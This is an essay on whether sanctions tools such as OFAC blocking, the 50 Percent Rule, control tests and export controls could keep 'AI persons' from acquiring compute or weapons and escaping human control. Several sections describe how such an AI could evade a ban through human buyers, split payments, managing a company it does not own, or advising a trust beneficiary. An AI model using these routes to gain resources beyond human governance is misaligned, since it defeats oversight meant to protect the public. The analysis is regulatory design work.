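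In a reply published alongside Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998), Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected that the study had examined whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. If a government gives way after both an embargo and an invasion, the embargo can get part of the credit under Elliott's test but not under Pape's. Pape's test seems fairer for sanctions that have to work on their own.

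Both sides mainly asked whether governments gave in, whereas Ahn and Ludema asked how much sanctioned companies lost. Neither question quite fits a ban on selling compute to AI persons. Such a ban most closely resembles what Pape calls a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary particular goods to prevent or delay improvements in its military. Pape treats this as a form of economic warfare, whose success depends on how much it reduces what the adversary can produce, and leaves it out of the count of successes and failures. Pape's low success rate is therefore not evidence that a compute ban would fail. The losses that Ahn and Ludema found don't show that it would work either, because an AI person that had lost a quarter of its revenue could still buy as many chips as before by spending less on other things.

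Some of Pape's reasons for expecting sanctions to fail would apply to AI persons better than others. He argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship before they give in to foreigners. An AI person has no nation to rally, although copies of an AI might make sacrifices for one another. He also argues that modern states can find substitutes for the goods they lose, and AI persons would have the same incentive to look for them, for example by using older chips or more efficient software.

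### Lists that forbid only some transactions

OFAC can restrict a party without freezing everything it owns. One of its rules, *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property*, covers orders that impose prohibitions "less than full blocking". In an answer about one sanctions programme, OFAC (2012) described an account that was not blocked but which a bank still could not operate without authorisation.

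The Sectoral Sanctions Identifications List is the best-studied example of a narrow list. Under the 2014 rules, Americans could not lend to listed Russian banks and arms makers for more than 30 days, or to listed energy companies for more than 90. The rules also barred Americans from supplying certain technology and services for deep-water, Arctic offshore or shale oil projects. Most other business remained legal. By December 2016 the list had 229 entries, while the United States had fully blocked 102 companies and other entities under its Ukraine-related programme.

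The United States has a still narrower list for companies that it links to China's military and surveillance industries. In June 2021 President Biden revised the rules and named 59 companies, including Huawei. The list barred Americans from buying or selling these companies' publicly traded securities, but not from buying their products. This list and most of the sectoral restrictions limit how a company raises money. A ban on AI persons would instead limit what they could buy, so the lists are useful models mainly because they separate forbidden transactions from permitted ones.

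That separation can fail. American officials designed the sectoral sanctions to avoid large immediate effects, yet Ahn and Ludema found that the targeted companies lost about 27 percent of their revenue, 48 percent of their assets and 37 percent of their staff relative to their peers. Subsidiaries in which a sanctioned company held only a minority stake also suffered, even though the sanctions did not legally apply to them. Banks and suppliers may have found it easier to avoid anyone connected with a sanctions list than to work out what the law allowed.

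Oddly, the same study found no clear loss of revenue, assets or staff among companies that the United States or the EU had fully blocked by name. Most of these were in weapons manufacturing and finance, where foreigners may have been avoiding sanctioned and unsanctioned companies alike. When Ahn and Ludema compared the blocked companies with companies from broader sectors, they found a modest loss of assets. These results don't show that full blocking is milder than a narrow ban, but they also can't show how much harsher it is.

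Keerati's *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, a second study of the 2014 sanctions, reached a very different result. It found that the lending ban almost completely stopped new foreign borrowing by the companies it covered, yet these companies shrank by 29 percent less than other Russian companies. They were generally large. When they turned to Russian banks for loans, the banks considered them safer than smaller borrowers and lent to them first, which left smaller companies to bear much of the harm.

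Keerati points out that Ahn and Ludema's comparison group included foreign companies, while Keerati's included only businesses operating in Russia. This difference may not fully explain the disagreement, because Ahn and Ludema adjusted for changes within each country and industry. Keerati's mechanism could still matter for AI persons. If a rich AI person could not buy advanced chips, it might outbid universities and small companies for older ones.

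The evidence is better for bans on particular goods. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 percent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) found that Russia's direct imports of the banned goods from those countries fell by 55 percent. Its imports of the same products from all countries fell by only 27 percent through 2023, because much of the trade went through third countries instead. A similar reduction in the compute reaching AI persons could delay them usefully, but it would not reliably keep any one AI person below a dangerous level of compute.

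### Blocking everything or barring two markets

The main argument for full blocking is that money can be spent on anything. An AI person that cannot buy chips in its own name can pay a human to buy them, and freezing its money makes this harder. Full blocking also means sellers don't have to enforce a ceiling on chips.

Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions combining export, import and financial restrictions succeeded 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for trade restrictions alone. This offers some support for harsh measures, but governments choose different sanctions for different disputes, so severity may not explain the difference. Financial sanctions alone succeeded in about 36 percent of cases, and their targets tended to be weaker and friendlier to begin with. The figures also combine cases with different goals. Governments usually wanted the target to change its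 policy or leadership, and only sometimes aimed to weaken its military, which is closer to the purpose of barring AI persons from compute and weapons.

The main argument against full blocking is that it would end the trade that, according to Salib and Goldstein, gives AIs a reason to keep the peace. A blocked AI person has no lawful deals to look forward to. An AI person blocked from the day it was created could own a million dollars but never lawfully spend any of it, so despite its formal rights it would have the same incentives as an AI with none.

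A general rule for all AI persons therefore has to be narrow, even though a narrow rule would be easier to evade. How much evasion would weaken it depends partly on what the helpers charge. Suppose an AI person has $10 million to spend on forbidden chips, and a human buyer demands a 30 percent premium for the risk of being caught. The AI person would get about $7.7 million worth of chips, or 23 percent less than it could have bought openly. Heavier penalties for helpers would raise the premium. But if the AI person grew 30 percent richer through lawful trade, it could pay the 30 percent premium and still get $10 million worth of chips.

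Governments could make evasion harder by supervising how AI persons spend their money. An AI person might make small payments freely but need a licence for any above a certain size, much as a bank needed permission to operate the restricted account that OFAC described in 2012. Investigators could then look for large payments to people who had no obvious reason to receive them. Licensing would delay lawful trade and add paperwork, and an AI person could still split a large payment into small ones, but supervision would preserve much more trade than a freeze.

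### Penalties that leave something to lose

An AI person that broke a narrow ban would need to face some penalty. Salib and Goldstein argue that courts should base it on how far the breach helped the AI towards a point where humans could no longer govern it. They would not base it on the harm done so far, because often there will be none. A thousand illegal chips in a warehouse, for example, have not hurt anyone. Under their standard, a small purchase by an AI already close to escaping control might deserve a heavier penalty than a large purchase by a weak one.

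This is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because nobody knows how much compute an AI would need to escape control. Regulators would probably have to use a rough substitute, such as how far the AI person had exceeded its compute limit. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that penalties on this scale would often look severe by human standards, and that excessive ones could stop AIs from trading productively. They are somewhat reassured by the idea that unusually competent actors find it easier to obey the rules. That may be true of a clear ban on missiles, but it is less convincing for a compute limit that even regulators find hard to define.

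A penalty also has to be large enough to make up for the chance that nobody notices the breach. If illegal chips are worth $10 million to an AI person and it has a one in four chance of being caught, only a penalty of more than $40 million would make the purchase a loss on average. If the AI person owns $15 million, neither a fine nor a freeze on everything it has can be large enough. The problem is worst for the most dangerous purchase, one that would put the AI person beyond the reach of any court. The AI person would expect to escape the penalty, so only sellers could stop it, by refusing to supply it.

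Penalties must also leave an AI person some reason not to commit worse violations. If it would lose everything for buying a hundred chips too many, the penalty would not deter it from buying a hundred thousand. Once OFAC has frozen all its property, further threats to that property have very little effect. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about AIs that expect humans to switch them off. It would be better to start with fines and the loss of particular permits, and reserve full blocking for serious or repeated attempts to obtain weapons or large amounts of compute.

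Even then, the AI person would still own the frozen money and might get it back, which gives a freeze an advantage over confiscation. A statute could use this by releasing a quarter of the money after each six months of verified good behaviour, provided the AI had enough compute to keep running in the meantime. Hufbauer and colleagues observe that when extensive sanctions are in place, the promise to lift them becomes an important incentive, as it did when Libya gave up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

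Ahn warns, however, that a promise to lift sanctions gives the target less reason to change its behaviour if their effects linger afterwards. Banks might continue to refuse to deal with an AI person long after OFAC had taken it off the list, and an AI that expected this would have little reason to earn its removal.

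## Does the 50 Percent Rule catch companies an AI person stands behind?

The 50 Percent Rule would catch the company if the AI person owned at least half of it. OFAC treats a company as blocked when blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of it, even if the company itself is not on any list. The rule would miss a company that an AI ran without owning any of it, which is the normal arrangement for an AI in business today. OFAC has begun to look beyond formal ownership, but mainly in cases where people pretended to give up something they owned.

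### How OFAC does the sums

The rule counts direct and indirect ownership. Sellers have to work out ownership themselves because OFAC does not publish a full list of the companies the rule covers.

Since August 2014, OFAC has added together the stakes that different blocked persons hold in a company, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*. If two blocked persons each own 25 percent, the company is blocked, even if they are under different sanctions programmes and have never met.

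When ownership is indirect, the rule can treat two companies differently even if a blocked person is entitled to the same share of their profits. Suppose a blocked person owns 50 percent of a parent company, which owns 50 percent of a subsidiary. The parent is blocked because of its owner, and the subsidiary is blocked because of its parent, although the blocked person is entitled to only a quarter of the subsidiary's profits. Now suppose the blocked person instead owns 25 percent of each of two parents, which each own half of a subsidiary. The blocked person is again entitled to a quarter of the subsidiary's profits, but the subsidiary is not blocked because neither parent is.

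At each level of ownership, OFAC counts a stake held by a blocked company in full and a stake held by an unblocked company as zero. This makes the calculation easy, but the results can be odd. If a blocked person owns half of the first company in a chain of four, and each company owns half of the next, the last company is blocked even though the person is entitled to only about 6 percent of its profits. A blocked person who owns 49 percent of both parents of a joint subsidiary is entitled to 49 percent of the subsidiary's profits, but the subsidiary isn't blocked.

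WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* quotes OFAC's long-standing position that the 50 Percent Rule "speaks only to ownership and not to control". Americans may therefore generally trade with a company that a blocked person runs but does not own, although OFAC can add the company to its list at any time. They still may not deal with the blocked person, so they can't enter a contract that person signs for the company.

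### Control tests in Europe

The European Union also sets the threshold at 50 percent and adds stakes together, but it considers control as well as ownership. Guidance from the Council of the European Union (2024) lists signs that a sanctioned person controls a company, such as the power to appoint most of its directors, a dominant influence in practice, or the right to use all or part of its assets. Any one of these creates a presumption of control, which the company can try to rebut. The Council also describes arrangements that should arouse suspicion, such as an adviser who has the final say over a company's activity despite a title that suggests otherwise, or a written agreement that lets someone with no shares decide alone on the company's business.

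Britain's ownership threshold is more than 50 percent, so exactly half is not enough. Its control test is broader than the EU's list because it includes what lawyers call hypothetical control. A&O Shearman's *UK OFSI and HMT publish insights from call for evidence* (2026) explains that a firm must ask whether a sanctioned person could direct a company's business if they wanted to. The test does not require proof that the person has ever done so.

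The British ownership and control test is meant to stop sanctioned people from hiding behind complex company structures, trusts or proxies, according to *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) by OFSI, the British counterpart of OFAC. OFSI asked firms how the test was working and received 42 responses. O'Kane (2026), in *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control*, reports that problems arose most often with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts, and that firms found it costly to judge control from limited information.

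English judges have also struggled with the control test. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* in October 2023, the Court of Appeal suggested that the test might make President Putin the controller of every company in Russia. The remark was not binding, and a High Court judge took a narrower view the next month.

### Deripaska and En+

In April 2018 OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and several companies linked to him, including En+, an energy and metals group, and its subsidiary Rusal, the world's second-largest aluminium producer. Aluminium prices rose sharply, and Rusal's operations from Ireland to Jamaica might have closed if OFAC had not issued temporary licences. The companies then spent eight months negotiating their removal from the list.

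In December 2018 OFAC told Congress that Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent and that he would get no cash. The Russian state bank VTB and a charitable foundation would each receive some of the shares. A share swap with the commodity trader Glencore would reduce the stake further.

A stake below 50 percent would have satisfied the 50 Percent Rule. But OFAC had also put En+ on the list by name, so it could insist on more. Deripaska may vote no more than 35 percent of the shares, and a trust must vote the rest of his stake the way most other shareholders vote. Eight of the twelve directors must have no business, professional or family ties to him. The companies must certify every month that they are complying, and they send OFAC their board minutes. If they break the agreement, OFAC can list them again.

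OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies in January 2019. Reuters' *U.S. lifts sanctions on Rusal, other firms linked to Russia's Deripaska* (2019) reported that eleven Republican senators had joined Democrats in a failed attempt to keep them. Critics argued that Deripaska retained too much control. The new arrangement separated the companies from Deripaska, who was close to the Russian state, but BOFIT (2019), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, pointed out that it did little to change the companies' own ties to the government.

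### Kerimov, Heritage Trust and GVA Capital

A trust has no shares to count under the 50 Percent Rule, because a trustee holds the property and beneficiaries receive the income or the assets. Heritage Trust, set up in Delaware in July 2017, held stakes in American companies, including $57 million in Uber and $141.5 million in Snap, according to Bloomberg's *Citi Oversaw $1 Billion for Trust US Tied to Sanctioned Oligarch* (2025). OFAC sanctioned the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov in April 2018 but did not block the trust until June 2022, when the trust held about $1.3 billion and was about to move everything abroad. OFAC concluded that Kerimov had kept an interest in the trust through a series of legal structures and front persons.

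Kuncha Kerimova, who created the trust, denies this in a suit against OFAC, described in Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025). She argues that the money was hers and meant for her descendants, and that the trust agreement names Kerimov as a "Prohibited person" who may receive nothing. She also complains that she has no way to contest the freeze, because OFAC's removal procedure covers parties on its list and the trust was never put on it. A company that OFAC considered a front for an AI could face the same difficulty.

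The penalty of almost $216 million against GVA Capital arose from the same trust. According to OFAC (2025), Kerimov agreed in 2016 to put $20 million into an American company. The money came from a Guernsey partnership owned by a British Virgin Islands company, which belonged to Heritage Trust. After OFAC listed Kerimov, GVA's lawyers advised that the partnership was not blocked, because nobody on the list nominally owned half of it. They also warned that Kerimov could not be involved in any sale, directly or indirectly.

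GVA went ahead with a transfer between the two offshore companies and then tried three times to sell or distribute the investment, worth $436 million at its peak. It dealt formally with the trust's American fiduciary, whose approval it needed for a sale, but in 2019 it first sent the terms to Kerimov's nephew, whom it understood to speak for him. OFAC decided that the lawyers had been wrong about the partnership, because Kerimov had an interest in it through the trust. Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Action Shows Risk of Not Recognizing That ‘Property Interests’ Include* (2025) calls it unusual that OFAC gave GVA no credit for taking legal advice, although GVA had ignored the half of the advice that would have kept it from violating sanctions.

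OFAC had strong evidence because GVA's managers had visited Kerimov at his estate in France to ask for the money. It also acted against IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, which paid about $11.5 million in December 2025 even though it had received false written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* explains that IPI's executives knew Kerimov was the source of the money and, in OFAC's view, should have known that he made the decisions. A chip distributor that received an order from an ordinary-looking company would rarely know as much about an AI behind the company.

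### Sham transactions and the bright line

In March 2026 OFAC published an advisory on how it treats sham transactions, in which a blocked person gives up property on paper but keeps an interest in it. In one example, an oligarch transferred a private jet to a trust for his wife and continued to fly in it. In another, Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four Liechtenstein foundations, one for each of his young children.

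OFAC listed seven warning signs:

- The terms of a transfer are commercially unreasonable.
- The new owner is a relative or close associate.
- The transfer has no clear purpose.
- The corporate structure is needlessly complex and involves higher-risk jurisdictions.
- The blocked person is still involved with the property.
- The transfer took place close to the date of designation.
- People give evasive answers about the blocked person's role.

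No sign is decisive, and firms are supposed to consider all the circumstances.

Davis Polk, a law firm, objects that this adds uncertainty to a rule whose main virtue was certainty. Under the 50 Percent Rule, a company was not blocked merely because a blocked person could direct it. Now a firm may also have to judge influence, and OFAC has given no examples of how a suspicious-looking arrangement could be found lawful. Many of the signs have innocent explanations. Rich people put money in trust for their children for many reasons, and someone who honestly sells a company because of sanctions will usually do so close to the date of designation. Davis Polk fears that the exception could apply so often that it displaces the rule.

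According to WilmerHale, the two can be reconciled because the 50 Percent Rule determines when ownership alone makes a company blocked, while a blocked person may have an interest in property without owning any shares. That position is coherent but gives a seller little certainty. It may also be vulnerable in court, because the advisory lacks the force of law and, after the Tornado Cash ruling, OFAC cannot assume that judges will accept its broad definitions. A court might agree that secretly keeping a company's profits is an interest in property but doubt that advising its managers is one.

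### The same test for chip exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) traditionally applied its Entity List only to the parties named on it, so a listed company's legally separate subsidiary could often buy what its parent could not. At the end of September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which copied OFAC's 50 percent test. The rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List, on a separate list of military buyers and, in some cases, on the SDN List. If a company's owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied.

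The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. About two weeks after the American extension took effect, China extended its own suspension of some export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

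The Affiliates Rule was in force too briefly to show whether an ownership test works for chips. Its history does show that a department can give up such a test in exchange for something unrelated. A legislature that wanted a lasting ownership test for AI persons would have to write it into the statute and limit the power to suspend it.

### Ten copies, a manager and a trust

If a legislature adopted the 50 Percent Rule for AI persons, any company they owned at least half of would be barred from buying weapons or large amounts of compute. Three examples show where the rule would work and where it would fail.

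If ten copies of an AI each own 5 percent of a company that wants to buy chips, their stakes add up to 50 percent and the company is barred. This is true whether the law counts the copies as ten AI persons or one, which is an advantage because AIs are hard to count. But if the ban applied only to listed AIs and officials had missed one copy, the total would be 45 percent and the company could buy the chips. A ban on all AI persons would avoid that problem, but officials would still have to find the copies. American rules generally require banks to identify only those who own at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, plus one individual who manages it, so none of the ten copies would appear in the bank's records.

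In the second example, a human owns all of a company and an AI runs it, a structure the A-corp would have by design. The AI chooses suppliers, signs contracts and spends $10 million a year, while the owner reads a short report every quarter. Because AI persons own none of the company, the 50 Percent Rule does not apply, no matter how much the AI spends. If OFAC had blocked the AI, Americans could not accept its signature, but the owner could sign instead.

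The EU's guidance would fit better because it covers people who own no shares but make a company's business decisions alone. The company might reply that the owner can dismiss the AI at any time. That would be a good answer if the owner sometimes overruled the AI and could find another manager, but not if nobody else understood the business.

In the third example, a trust holds $5 million for a human beneficiary who has the power to direct its investments and does whatever an AI suggests. The AI suggests buying servers and letting it use them. If the AI had supplied the money, the case would resemble OFAC's account of Heritage Trust, and officials could argue that the AI had never really given it up. If the beneficiary's grandmother had supplied it, the AI would have had no earlier interest to conceal. The case would then fall outside OFAC's recommendation to check for its warning signs where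 a blocked person had a "prior, documented interest" in the property.

EU law also covers people who act at a sanctioned party's direction, which might include this beneficiary. But investigators would have to distinguish instructions from advice, and many people ask AIs for advice about money. A beneficiary who follows every suggestion may be obeying the AI or may just think its advice is good. Investigators would learn more from what happens when the beneficiary refuses. If the AI can then cut off a salary or another benefit, its suggestions are closer to orders.

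### Why management is the largest gap

Oligarchs who evade sanctions usually want to keep their wealth, so they need some claim on the property, or at least a relative they trust, and investigators can look for either. An AI that wants compute only needs to use it. A company could run its chips every night on work the AI chose for its own purposes, while the human owner kept title to the chips and all the company's profits. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to who benefits from compute. The EU's test of who has the right to use a company's assets is a better guide.

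The advisory on sham transactions would not close this gap. Four of its seven warning signs concern a transfer of property, and an AI that has only ever been a manager has nothing to transfer. The other three (complexity, involvement and evasive answers) could apply, but they are weak evidence without a former owner to connect them to.

If a company counts as an AI person because an AI runs it, officials have to decide who runs the company before they can apply the ban. The 50 Percent Rule could then extend the ban to the company's subsidiaries, but it could not identify the parent company as an AI person, so a ban on AI persons would also need a control test.

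### What a control test would cost

Sellers can usually check ownership against documents that change only occasionally. But an AI's authority within a company could change in seconds if someone edited its permissions, and outsiders would not see the change. A seller's check on a customer might therefore be out of date within hours.

Britain's version would be especially hard to apply. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account and ordering system could direct much of the company's business, even if it never did. A test that counts hypothetical control might therefore cover many ordinary companies that had given software broad permissions, including ones whose owners supervised it closely.

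Even a fairly accurate test would produce many mistakes. Suppose a chip distributor has 1,000 corporate customers, of which AIs control 20, and its checks are right 90 percent of the time. It would flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980. Humans would control about five in six of the flagged companies.

Legislators could restore some certainty by defining control as holding particular powers. For example, a company might count as AI-run if an AI could commit more than $100,000 without a human's approval. Sellers could check this if companies had to register their AIs' permissions. But companies would probably set their limits just below the threshold, much as shareholders stop at 49 percent, and they could also avoid the rule by having a human approve every request without reading it.

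Another option is to leave the judgement to officials and apply it only to customers that want weapons or a great deal of compute. Following the En+ agreement, officials might require directors with no ties to the AI or its developer, monthly certificates and access to board minutes, and keep the power to withdraw permission. Those terms took eight months to negotiate for one group of companies, so this could not work for everyone who rents a server, but it might work for the much smaller number of companies that buy chips by the thousand. The human directors would need to understand those orders, and have enough information from sources other than the AI, to know when to refuse one.

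## Can one country's ban bind sellers in other countries?

The United States has two ways to reach sellers abroad. It can threaten to cut foreign banks and traders off from the American market, or it can claim authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology. Threats have driven most companies out of forbidden trades without ending those trades, because one large country willing to continue can be enough to sustain them. Claiming authority over goods looks more promising for compute, which depends on a few suppliers, but it would do much less to restrict weapons.

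### Choosing between the target and the dollar

Primary sanctions apply to a country's own people and companies, and to transactions that touch its territory. If they stop an American firm from selling machine parts to a Russian factory, a Turkish firm can sell the parts instead. Secondary sanctions threaten the Turkish firm even if its sale has no link to the United States. Koning (2024), who writes about money and payments, argues that primary sanctions mostly shift trade to new routes and that secondary sanctions do far more because they also apply to the replacement sellers.

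The threat works through the banking system. A bank in Istanbul that sends dollars for its customers usually needs an account at a bank in New York, called a correspondent account. OFAC can order the New York bank to close that account, or it can block the Istanbul bank altogether. The Istanbul bank may have broken no law that applies to it, but it has to choose between keeping its sanctioned customers and keeping the customers who need dollars.

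Suppose a bank earns $500 million a year from business that needs dollars and $2 million from Russian customers. Even a 1 percent chance of losing the dollar business costs it $5 million on average, so it should drop the Russian customers. A provincial bank that earns nothing in dollars doesn't have this reason to drop them.

The American threat is credible against a small bank. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed cutting the Swiss bank MBaer off from correspondent accounts, citing the bank's support for illicit actors linked to Russia and Iran, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Sanctions and Export Controls Update* (2026). The Treasury used a law against money laundering rather than sanctions, but the punishment would be much the same.

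### Russia's payments after December 2023

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened sanctions on foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry. Tandon (2023), in *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*, quotes the national security adviser's warning that supporters of the war were "at risk of losing access to the US financial system". Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that the order covered significant transactions for certain blocked parties, whether the bank acted "knowingly or unknowingly".

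Turkish banks halted all transactions with Russia for a month. Turkish exports to Russia in January 2024 were 39 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Reuters figures cited on Koning's blog, Moneyness (2024). China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April, and trade between China and Russia fell sharply.

The fall in Chinese trade did not last. In May, Russian companies began making arrangements with smaller Chinese banks, and GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* describes trade recovering in the second half of 2024. We would expect this if small banks had fewer dollars at stake. bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* found that imports had become slower and more expensive but trade volumes had changed little.

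CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* reports that Russia's total imports of sensitive goods, such as those with military uses, largely recovered within a year of the 2022 invasion because China and Hong Kong replaced much of what the West stopped selling. Turkish exports of these goods to Russia fell through 2023 and 2024, while exports from India and later other countries rose. The total passing through such intermediaries did decline, but the timing only loosely matched particular sanctions. CSIS still credits the campaign with raising Russia's costs and restricting its access to better technology. Keeping up the pressure also took more work, as the share of new targets that were people and companies outside Russia rose from about 5 percent in 2022 to 33 percent in 2025.

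Threatening a large country is harder. If the United States punished a major Chinese bank, American companies might be unable to pay their Chinese suppliers. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Why haven’t sanctions stopped Russia*, questions whether Washington wants to strain its relations with China or the United Arab Emirates.

India also kept buying Russian oil despite new American tariffs. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025) reports that India had saved an estimated $17 billion by buying more of the oil since the war began. The tariffs were forecast to cut its exports to the United States from $86.5 billion to about $50 billion in a single year. Governments evidently don't weigh these threats only by the money involved.

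### Iranian oil after 2018

The United States fully restored its sanctions on Iran in November 2018, after leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement. Some buyers received waivers, which expired in May 2019. The US Energy Information Administration's *Report on Iranian Petroleum and Petroleum Products Exports* (2025) uses tanker tracking to estimate Iran's petroleum exports afterward.

| Year | Total crude exports (thousand barrels a day) | To China | Elsewhere |
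|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2,014 | 597 | 1,417 |
| 2019 | 704 | 303 | 401 |
| 2020 | 370 | 311 | 59 |
| 2021 | 846 | 706 | 140 |
| 2022 | 992 | 834 | 158 |
| 2023 | 1,327 | 1,189 | 138 |
| 2024 | 1,483 | 1,444 | 40 |

Total exports fell by 82 percent in two years, although the pandemic also reduced demand in 2020. By 2024 they had returned to almost three-quarters of their 2018 level, though exports to countries other than China were still 97 percent below the 2018 figure. The sanctions deterred nearly every buyer outside China, but China bought most of what the others had given up.

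These estimates involve some judgement, because from 2020 EIA counts cargoes recorded as bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam or an unknown destination as going to China. It is probably right to do so. The Center on Global Energy Policy points out that Chinese customs recorded no Iranian oil in 2023, while recorded imports from Malaysia had risen from 242,000 barrels a day in 2019 to 1.1 million. The buyers were small independent refineries, which had less to lose from American penalties than China's big state oil companies. Iran's isolation forced it to sell at a discount, which the trade press put at $13 to $20 a barrel in September 2023.

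A naval blockade stopped Iran's oil exports after sanctions had failed to. Iranian officials put exports before the 2026 war at 1.66 million barrels a day, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iranian oil continued reaching customers despite sanctions, EIA data shows* (2026). MarineLink's *Iran Reaches Seven Weeks Without Crude Exports Due to US Hormuz Blockade* (2026) reports that no Iranian crude passed through the Strait of Hormuz to China in the seven weeks after the United States reimposed the blockade on 14 July. Iran's exports were zero in September, according to gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Flows Rise to Average 81% of Pre-war Rate in September* (2026). In early November, Maritime Logistics Professional's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran’s Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) found no sign of loading since 17 September among tankers still broadcasting their positions.

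Blockades suggest that controlling a point through which all the goods must pass works better than trying to deter every possible buyer. But a blockade is an act of war, so it isn't a model for regulating chip sales.

### Banks that refuse too much

According to Koning, Executive Order 14114 at first covered dealings with about 1,200 names, and banks could still serve other Russians. Turkish banks nevertheless stopped opening accounts for any Russian customer. This is over-compliance, in which a firm refuses more business than the law requires. It often makes sense for the firm, because checking each customer costs money and a mistake could cost far more. The banks' caution looked more justified in June 2024, when OFAC extended the threat of sanctions to dealings with almost everyone blocked under its main Russia order.

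Exemptions don't reliably solve the problem. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) notes that companies often over-comply despite them and regularly keep restrictions in place after a government lifts the sanctions.

If the United States threatened foreign banks over AI persons' chip purchases, many would probably close every AI person's account, even that of an AI that only keeps a bakery's books. A narrow ban at home would then become almost full blocking abroad, and AI persons would lose the lawful trade that is supposed to give them a reason to keep the peace. They would also have to move their money to banks with no American business, which have the least reason to enforce the ban. Threatening only those who sell or finance large amounts of compute would be safer.

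### Laws that forbid compliance

The European Union adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to resist American sanctions on Cuba. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex. It also makes foreign judgments based on those laws unenforceable in the EU and lets companies sue to recover their losses. The EU added the restored American sanctions on Iran to the annex in 2018.

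Many European companies left Iran anyway. Telekom Deutschland cancelled the telephone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank on the US sanctions list. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a firm could cancel a contract without giving reasons, but would have to prove it was not obeying American sanctions if the evidence suggested that it was. The court also allowed judges to consider how much the firm would lose by keeping the contract. Telekom Deutschland's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

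Britain, France and Germany also set up INSTEX, a payment channel meant to avoid the dollar, in January 2019. It did not complete its first transaction until March 2020, and CSIS reports that it handled only a few transactions before winding down in 2023.

The statute may face another test over Cuba. In May 2026 the White House issued an order, modeled on its Russia sanctions, threatening foreign banks that deal with blocked Cuban parties. CSIS expects most firms to decide that their Cuban business is too small to justify risking their access to dollars. It also warns that each such choice gives allies a reason to use other payment systems. China's payment system now handles more than $100 billion a day.

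China can retaliate more forcefully. Its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets the government freeze the property of those who help impose or carry out discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those targeted can also sue companies that comply. A bank that refuses a Chinese customer to avoid a penalty in New York could therefore be sued in Shanghai.

An AI person registered in China might count as a Chinese organisation under this law. A ban on selling compute to any AI person, wherever it was registered, would be harder to portray as discrimination against China than a list of mostly Chinese names. That is a good reason to define the ban by status, although a government could still use the issue as leverage in negotiations.

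### Following the technology

The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to some foreign-made goods because of how they were made. A foreigner who breaks the rule breaks American law, whereas one who ignores a secondary sanction may only risk being sanctioned in turn.

The seller of a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Malaysia may need an American licence, even if no American takes part and the chip contains no American parts. The Commerce Department's rules require a licence if the sale meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chips usually meet this condition because nearly every advanced factory uses American equipment. Second, the type of chip, its destination or a party to the sale must bring it within a restriction. An older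 test counts the American content of a foreign product and usually applies only when that content exceeds 25 percent of the product's value.

In 2020 the Commerce Department used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, which was on the Entity List. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it that September. The American government had leverage over TSMC because a chip maker that defied the rule could lose access to the machines, spare parts and software it needs to operate. The government therefore did not have to find each bank that might carry a payment.

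The disk-drive maker Seagate shows how this can fail. Its only two competitors stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate decided that the rule did not cover its drives and sold Huawei more than 7.4 million of them, worth about $1.1 billion, over about the next year. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, the department's largest penalty of this kind. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to a Chinese firm on the Entity List. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity, that was the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

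The Commerce Department could probably write a similar rule for AI persons abroad without waiting for Congress, because export law lets it restrict particular uses and users without a declared emergency. The rule might require a licence to export more than a set number of advanced chips if the buyer or final user was an AI person. It would not cover sales within the United States. It might also miss rented compute, since the department has traditionally treated renting out computing time as a service, not an export of the chips.

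### Can countries competing for registrations defeat a ban?

LoPucki (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Entities* that governments would find it almost impossible to get rid of companies run by software. A founder could set up two companies, put an algorithm in charge of both, make each the sole owner of the other, and then leave. Each company would still have an owner, which avoids the disputed question of whether American law allows companies without one.

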